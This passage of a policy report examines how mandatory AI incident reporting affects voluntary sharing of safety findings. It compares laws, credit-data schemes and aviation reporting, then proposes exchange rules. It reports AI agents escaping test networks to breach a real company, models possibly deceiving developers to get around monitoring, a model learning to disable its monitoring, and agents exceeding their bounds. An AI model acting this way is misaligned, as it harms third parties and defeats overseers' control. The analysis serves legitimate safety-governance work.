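| 2022 | 79 | 23.1 | Banks must supply the rest |
| 2023 | 85 | 23.1 | In force |

By 2019, two years before the duty took effect, lenders were already sharing data on 93 per cent of the accounts they would share in 2023. The growth is therefore evidence of the effect of a credible threat of legislation more than of the duty itself. The 2024 review concluded that the prospect of legislation probably prompted the major banks and others to share data.

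Banks were also under pressure from a royal commission investigating misconduct by banks and from the financial regulator's review of its guidance on responsible lending. They needed time to build their systems, and National Australia Bank had already sent data to one bureau for private analysis. Some of the growth would probably have come without a bill, though it seems very unlikely that participation would have risen so quickly from under 1 per cent.

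There is little sign that the mandate crowded out voluntary sharing. The number of lenders sharing positive data almost doubled between 2020 and 2023, although the law compelled only the major banks to share it. ARCA's chairman told a Senate committee that other lenders had joined or were close to joining because of the planned mandate, according to the Parliament of Australia. Once the major banks' records were in the pool, a small lender had much more to gain by contributing its own.

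The size of this effect is uncertain because ARCA's figures are hard to reconcile. ARCA estimated that lenders were sharing positive data on 92 per cent of accounts by June 2020, but the 22 million accounts in the table are only 73 per cent of the 30.1 million it thought existed. The major banks held 55 per cent of all accounts, so other lenders must have supplied a substantial share on either figure.

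The law also preserved the give-to-get rule. According to the Australian Treasury's *Explanatory Statement, National Consumer Credit Protection Amendment (Mandatory Credit Reporting) Regulations 2021* (2021), a bureau may share a participating bank's positive data only with lenders that have also joined the reciprocity scheme and supply data at the same level. The reporting duty therefore added data to the scheme instead of replacing it. A law that required reports only to a regulator would not have this effect.

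Some gaps remain among car lenders and "buy now, pay later" firms. National Australia Bank now wants the duty to cover most or all lenders. A firm that has to share has good reason to want its competitors to share too. The 2024 review recommended no major expansion, because voluntary participation was already fairly strong.

### The UK and public credit registers

The UK started with a much stronger voluntary scheme and has moved towards compulsion. The Credit Information Market Interim Working Group's *What the Credit Reporting Governance Body should do* (2024) said that SCOR, the credit industry's reciprocity committee, had achieved much within a narrow remit, but proposed a successor that would police data quality as well as the sharing rules.

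In February 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed a legal duty for any lender that already shares information with at least one designated credit bureau to share the same information with the others. This would make the pools more consistent, but it wouldn't bring in lenders that share with none of them. It might even discourage those lenders from starting, since sharing with one bureau would oblige them to share with all. The consultation closed in May (FCA, 2026), so there are no results to test this against.

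If countries with compulsory public credit registers have fewer private credit bureaus, the registers may have crowded out the bureaus, or governments may have set up registers because lenders weren't sharing information. Jappelli and Pagano's *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults* supports the second explanation. It found that public intervention was more likely where private arrangements hadn't arisen and the law protected creditors poorly. It also found more lending and fewer signs of default where lenders shared information, whether the arrangement was public or private.

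### Compulsory and voluntary reports in aviation

Aviation has used mandatory and voluntary reporting together for decades. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an approach instruction and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain for the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA.

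The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began receiving the reports. NASA removes names before passing on the lessons. The FAA generally doesn't use the reports as evidence, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot files within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

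Airlines must still notify federal accident investigators immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents. Pilots have filed well over a million voluntary reports while this duty was in force, so compulsory reporting doesn't have to destroy voluntary reporting. But nobody knows how many reports they would have filed without the duty. The waiver appeals to pilots because it protects their licences. An AI developer has no such licence, so a similar scheme would have to offer it something else, such as a limit on how the government could use its reports.

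### The AI rules as they stand

The main AI rules differ in what developers must report, how soon, and to whom. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the American and European deadlines, and Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan the Australian government announced on 10 November.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union | Australia, proposed |
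|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires serious harm | The same definition | A "serious incident", such as serious harm to health, property or critical infrastructure | An "incident", not yet defined |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice, depending on severity | "Rapidly" |
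| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | State government | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Federal government |
| Confidentiality | Reports are exempt from public-records requests | Apparently similar to California's | Officials must protect confidential information | Undecided |
| Near misses | Only some cases of deception by a model | The same | Generally not covered | Under consideration |
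| Internal use | Covered if the incident meets the definition | The same | Not clearly covered | Probably covered |

California also requires large developers to send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the state to report to its governor and legislature, but doesn't require it to share the lessons with other developers.

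New York's law takes effect in January 2027. California, New York and Illinois define an incident the same way, so a gap in that definition affects all three.

The Hugging Face breach exposed such a gap. A California official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena explain the likely reason. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth has three conditions:

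- The model must use deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents may have done this, or they may simply have used every available means to solve the task.
- The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The breach arguably meets this condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and hadn't planned an attack on a real company.
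- The incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the hardest condition to meet, because the breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries.

Under the law, a developer does not have to report an incident until it knows how dangerous the incident was, even though the report is supposed to help officials find that out.

European law has a similar gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that harm to "property" seems to mean damage to physical objects, which the breach didn't cause. The European Commission has tried to work around this by addressing cybersecurity incidents in its guidelines. OpenAI did notify the EU, but GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, notes that the EU requires neither an independent investigation nor regular sharing of the lessons with other developers.

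As they stand, these laws probably do little to crowd out voluntary sharing, because they cover so few of the findings that developers might exchange. They also do little to strengthen it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in the summer that didn't trigger California's law. Google explained its silence by saying that its model had done no damage, which closely resembles the legal test. That explanation is consistent with Google using the legal minimum as its standard, though the resemblance may be a coincidence.

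OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Like National Australia Bank, OpenAI has already had to disclose a lot, and a stricter law would make its competitors do the same.

### Which designs favour sharing?

A duty to report incidents is less likely to discourage voluntary sharing if it starts when a developer discovers an event, whether or not the developer tells anyone else. Lawmakers could also specify that sending a warning to other developers doesn't prove that an incident was reportable. Without such a rule, a lawyer might reasonably advise engineers not to send warnings.

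Limits on how officials may use a report would help too. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which would protect developers that report early and candidly. An Australian government review, prompted when OpenAI agents infiltrated a government health website, recommended exploring similar protection for reports of incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The government accepted the recommendation but didn't mention such protection when it announced its proposed law. A safe harbour shouldn't cover serious misconduct, just as the aviation waiver doesn't cover crimes. Otherwise a developer could escape punishment by reporting itself first.

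Near misses are the main point of disagreement. GovAI wants to require developers to report them, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use, while the Forum prefers voluntary channels for most near misses. Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that "AI incident" had no agreed definition as of July 2025.

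The Forum is right that a very broad duty would overwhelm officials with minor reports and could make developers reluctant to record small failures. But the warning about unsealed tests didn't visibly spread through the voluntary channel before the summer of 2026. A duty limited to cases in which a model got out of its test environment would cover the most worrying near misses and leave the rest to the exchange.

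Deadlines can also be too demanding. The Forum objects to deadlines that assume a developer has already found the root cause, because such deadlines lead to unreliable reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a full account later, which would largely meet this objection. The first notice could go to the government and other developers at the same time.

The effect of mandatory reporting on voluntary sharing probably depends most on what happens to the reports afterwards. In Australia, the credit data that banks had to supply went into the shared pool, which gave other lenders a reason to join. An AI incident report that stays within government gives other developers no reason to join an exchange. GovAI recommends that regulators make sure the lessons reach the whole industry. A government could instead give the most detailed lessons only to developers that contribute to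 an exchange, but withholding safety warnings from the others is much harder to justify than withholding credit records.

A threat of legislation works better when everyone can see whether firms have done enough to avoid it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three state lawmakers, including those who wrote California's and New York's AI safety laws, called on developers to form an industry-wide safety pact. Australia's government had given lenders a deadline, a stated consequence and a target of 40 per cent, which it could set because it knew roughly how many accounts there were. Nobody outside the AI developers knows how many safety findings they have, so a legislator would have to set a target for something countable, such as the share of test runs that each developer has searched for escapes.

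## Which rules would suit an exchange among a few unequal AI developers?

Since the summer of 2026, AI companies have proposed two new bodies that could handle incident reports alongside the Frontier Model Forum. Neither seems to have started work by early December. Their plans are useful mainly for what each would add to the Forum's voluntary agreement.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the more detailed plan. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA announced in July, days after the Hugging Face breach, and which the Linux Foundation now runs. Under the August draft, as Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes it, members would report any incident in which an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator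 suspects it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses.

Under the draft, believing that the target was simulated would not exempt an event from reporting, because "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

The draft also sets deadlines:

- Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
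- They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
- They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevented it.
- They would report on repairs within 90 days.

Members would have to keep the agent's prompts, actions and credentials so investigators could reconstruct what happened. Government agencies could observe but not control the exchange, and no single company would control its findings. The draft states no penalties and has no safe harbour for members that disclose damaging details. The Linux Foundation says the aim is learning rather than blame or enforcement.

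SAFE's main weakness is its membership. The alliance has more than 100 members, including Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, but Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI weren't among them. All four had incidents to report that summer. When asked whether members would share with rivals, NVIDIA's Mark Weatherford pointed to how many had joined, but conceded that some would always ask whether sharing was best for their own company. The number of members doesn't show whether they will share, because free-riders join too.

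In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. No final version seems to have appeared since.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a separate plan for an AI standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027.

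李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the fullest public account of SAFA's functions. SAFA would write rules for reporting incidents, accredit independent auditors, support outside testing before models are released, and spell out how developers should keep their voluntary promises. The planners hadn't decided who could join or whether SAFA would test models itself. They didn't expect the first evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, and some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry.

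SAFA is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. US law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that it expels can't simply continue its business, but SAFA would have no such power over a developer. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support. SAFA's enforcement powers were still unknown in late September.

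A large developer may also refuse to join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

### Information-sharing centres with tiered access

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI information-sharing centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to pass on warnings about AI threats to operators of critical infrastructure. The government doesn't seem to have announced the centre's opening. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans a community in which organisations can exchange lessons from incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST also plans voluntary principles for incidents in which agents exceed their task during training or testing. These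 principles could give an exchange common definitions, though NIST isn't proposing to run one.

Experts seem to want better sharing but aren't sure it is the best use of money. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked information and incident sharing second among security priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Three contributors work for Irregular, which could profit from the paper's recommendations. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked for bias.

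A centre with tiered access would give members different amounts of detail. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a tiered system that OpenAI proposed in October for flaws in widely used software. Early access would depend on an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Some organisations would receive only signs of attack, while others would get working attack code. An AI centre could similarly send a full jailbreak to developers whose models are vulnerable, and only advice to a bank that uses one of those models.

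Outside researchers also need a way to report flaws to the exchange. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, explain that researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to every affected developer.

In an October letter reported in Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a body that would register and publish serious incidents, because they say voluntary commitments aren't enough. Developers may be less candid about incidents that will be published than about those kept confidential.

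The federal centre has no published rules to compare, but the other plans differ from the Forum in several ways:

| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE draft | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Firms that develop or deploy frontier models at scale | Developers, users, cloud firms, researchers and others | Undecided |
| Duty to contribute | Voluntary, with no published minimum | Listed incidents and some near misses | SAFA would write the reporting rules |
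| Verification | None published | Members preserve evidence, but no routine audit described | Accredited auditors |
| Sanction | None published | None described | Not yet known |
| Outsiders | Pilot planned with other frontier developers | Affected organisations get notice, and everyone gets published guidance | Standards could apply to any model above a threshold |

An exchange could combine these plans, taking its reporting duties from SAFE, its auditors from SAFA and its confidential channel from the Forum. It would still need rules on what each member receives and what happens to a member that withholds data.

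### Warnings for everyone, tools for contributors

Urgent warnings should go to every developer that could use them, including non-members and members that have contributed nothing, because an accident at any of them could hurt the public and the other developers. A short warning, such as "check whether your sealed tests can reach the internet", need not reveal a capability secret.

Giving warnings to expelled firms makes membership less valuable. In the six-firm game, suppose two-thirds of each finding's value lies in the warning. An expelled firm that still got the warnings would receive 20 a year instead of 10, only 1.5 less than an honest member. Expulsion would then deter only firms with a discount factor of at least 0.70, up from 0.23. The exchange should accept this weaker deterrent because the game leaves out the people an accident would harm, but it will need other penalties.

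Some warnings would also help attackers. OpenAI notes in its plan for software flaws that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". If a jailbreak still works, the exchange should therefore alert affected developers, including non-members, and give them a fixed time to respond before telling the public. It does not need to delay a warning about a badly configured test network.

Give-to-get rules fit evaluation sets, testing software and detailed analyses better. A developer that loses access to these can usually build its own. That takes time and money, but losing access doesn't leave the developer unaware of a danger. Members can also trade these on more equal terms, category by category, because most developers have tests of some kind.

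However, this rule could deny good tests to a weak developer, which may need them more than anyone. Such a developer should be able to earn access by contributing labour, and the exchange should release any test the developer needs to detect an urgent fault.

### The 2025 mutual evaluation

OpenAI and Anthropic made a trade of this kind in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other already sold, and relaxed some of its usual safeguards so that the other could test more freely. Both published their results on 27 August.

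OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were good at putting their operator's instructions ahead of a user's conflicting ones, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

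Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and trying to preserve themselves. It found o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests.

The exercise shows that close competitors can exchange unflattering results without a points system. Each gave and received results at about the same time, so neither had to trust the other to reciprocate later. They also published simultaneously, so neither could see what the other had published before deciding what to release.

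But the models were already on sale, so each company could have run many of the same tests as an ordinary customer. Neither had to reveal an unreleased model or a failure during training. The scores don't rank the companies fairly, because each developed its tests mainly while working on its own models. A single exercise also can't show whether companies would keep exchanging results once one of them had much more to hide.

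Pairing also takes more work in a larger group. If each of six developers tested the models of all the others, together they would run 30 evaluations. A shared team could test all six models with everyone's tests, but the developers would have to trust the team with those tests.

Elon Musk has since proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). That would be a much harder trial of simultaneous exchange. It would also show competitors how strong an unreleased model was, so an independent evaluator may be a better choice for pre-release testing.

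### Reports, searches and audits

Developers should have to report when specified events occur, because annual quotas reward trivial submissions and punish firms that really have little to report. SAFE's list of incidents is a good starting point, but an exchange among developers should add failures contained within the company, such as a model that learns to disable its monitoring during training.

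Near misses belong on the list too. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the security researcher Jacob Krell argues that reports of near misses will be SAFE's most valuable, because nobody publishes an account of an agent that probes a boundary and fails.

There may be too many cases to report individually. Fladgate cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents exceeded acceptable bounds. If there were 30,000 such cases and each took an hour to write up, the work would occupy nearly 17 people full-time for a year. The exchange could instead require one report for each cause, with a count of the cases and a few examples. It would also need the clearly scoped definitions that the Frontier Model Forum (2026) recommends for incident reporting, or members would argue about which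 cases count.

A developer could avoid this duty by not looking, so each member should search its test and internal-use records every month. A member that finds nothing should describe its search in a statement signed by a senior executive.

An auditor could test a member's search for escapes by planting fake records of them in its logs. Suppose the auditor plants 20 and requires the member to find at least 16. A search that finds 90 per cent of escapes would pass about 96 per cent of the time, while one that finds half would pass less than 1 per cent of the time. The auditor would also need to see everything the search found, since a member could find all the planted records and not report a real one.

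Members may object that the logs contain their capability secrets, and this is probably the hardest objection to overcome. The auditor can work on the developer's own computers and take away only a pass or fail result, but it still has to read some of the logs. Embedded evaluators might be able to do the audit if developers let them report to the exchange.

### Fees, labour and penalties

Members should pay for the exchange in proportion to their AI revenue, but their votes shouldn't depend on their fees. Suppose the exchange costs $10 million a year. Developers with AI revenues of $60 billion, $6 billion and $60 million would pay about $9.1 million, $900,000 and $9,000. This is cheap for the smallest, but the exchange would depend almost entirely on the largest for its funding, and that developer could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a decision. With six members of more similar size,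 the exchange could limit each member's fee to a quarter of the budget.

The amount of testing labour each member contributes should depend on how many safety staff it has, but should take up only a small fraction of their time, so that the requirement doesn't discourage hiring.

A member that withholds a finding should face penalties that don't make it more dangerous. The exchange could start with a private warning, then report the breach to the other members' chief executives, then require the member to contribute extra labour or money, and then remove its access to shared tools. Expulsion should come last, and even an expelled developer should keep receiving urgent safety warnings.

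A member can leave instead of accepting a penalty, which limits how large a penalty can be. In the version of the game with free warnings, membership is worth 1.5 a year more than staying outside, so a firm with a discount factor of 0.8 would pay a fine of up to 7.5 to remain. Withholding one finding saves it 3.5. If the others always discover this a year later, a fine between 4.4 and 7.5 deters the firm without driving it out. If they have only an even chance of discovering it, the fine has to be at least 8.75, and the firm would leave rather than pay it.

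Better audits can make a modest penalty effective, but a voluntary exchange can't make up for poor audits with heavier fines, because members can leave instead of paying. Heavier fines would work only if customers, insurers or the law made leaving more expensive.

### Letting small developers in

A small or new developer should be able to join without a stock of old findings. It could start as a provisional member that receives urgent warnings from the first day, must search its own records, and can use shared tools in return for doing some testing. After a year, an independent panel could grant it full membership, which would also lower the antitrust risk.

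More members mean more chances of a leak. The exchange can limit the damage by giving each member only what it needs, as in OpenAI's plan for software flaws. Vetting more members also takes more time. Weatherford said in October that the Linux Foundation had "hundreds and hundreds" of companies waiting for approval to join the alliance. An exchange limited to firms that build models or run advanced agents would have far fewer applicants.

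### One incident, from discovery to repair

Suppose developers A and B are large members of the exchange, C is a small member, and D is not a member. All four use the same contractor for cybersecurity tests. The contractor has accidentally left the test network connected to the internet.

| Time | What happens | How a developer could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 am | An engineer at A sees that an agent has entered a real company's server. Her message to a colleague starts the clock. | A could discourage staff from writing such messages |
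| Monday, 3 pm | A stops the tests and tells the company. | A could decide that the agent did no harm and tell nobody |
| Tuesday, 9 am | A sends the data steward a short warning. By noon the steward has published it without A's name. | A could leave out the cause |
| Tuesday, 3 pm | B, C and D disconnect their tests from the internet. | D could use the warning and never report its own incidents |
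| Friday | A sends its confidential report. The contractor tells the steward which other customers used the network. | A could trim the report, and the contractor's contracts could forbid it to answer |
| Day 10 | B reports two similar incidents. C reports that it found none in 4,000 runs. | B could report only one, and C could search carelessly |
| Day 14 | Members that have finished their searches receive a program that checks for similar faults. | A member could rush its search to get the program |
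| Day 30 | A publishes a factual account. | A could cite legal reasons for delay |
| Day 45 | An auditor checks B's search results and plants fake records in C's logs. | B could keep serious incidents in a separate log |
| Day 90 | A and B report their permanent repairs, and the auditor tests them. | Either could fix only the network that the auditor sees |

The rivals have a temporary fix 30 hours after A discovers the problem, before A has written a full report. By then, B has little reason to hide its own incidents, because the steward is about to learn from the contractor that B used the same network. If the fault had been in A's own system, the exchange would have depended only on A's searches and the auditor to find it.

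Reporting to the government would remain a separate duty. In slides published by NIST, the Forum says it isn't involved in mandatory incident reporting. But A could reuse most of its confidential report, and the exchange could accept the same format.

The faster warning would have made only a modest difference in 2026. A one-day deadline would have brought Anthropic's disclosure forward by about five days, but the company's earliest incident had already gone unnoticed for about three months. Monthly searches might have found it in May. Anthropic needed only about a day to find its three incidents once it started looking, though OpenAI's disclosure had given it a good idea of what to look for.
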